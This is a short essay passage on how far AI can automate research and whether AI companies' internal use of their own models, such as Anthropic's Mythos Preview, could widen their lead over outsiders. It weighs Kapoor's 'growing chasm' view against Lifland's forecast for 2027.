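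AI developers can adopt their own models much faster than a hospital can, and Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview. If AI mainly speeds up software research, slow adoption elsewhere would widen the gap between AI companies and everyone else, and releasing every model the day it was ready wouldn't remove it.

Much therefore depends on how far AI can automate research. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 don't contradict this, since a computer can check a proof. METR's estimate of a doubling likewise applies to well-defined tasks.

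Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 requires AI to also become good at the less well-defined parts of research, such as choosing which experiments are worth running. If it does, the insiders' advantage could grow roughly as projected, and sooner. If AI remains poor at those parts, human researchers will still limit the pace of research inside the companies, and a lag of a few months will put outsiders at much less of a disadvantage.
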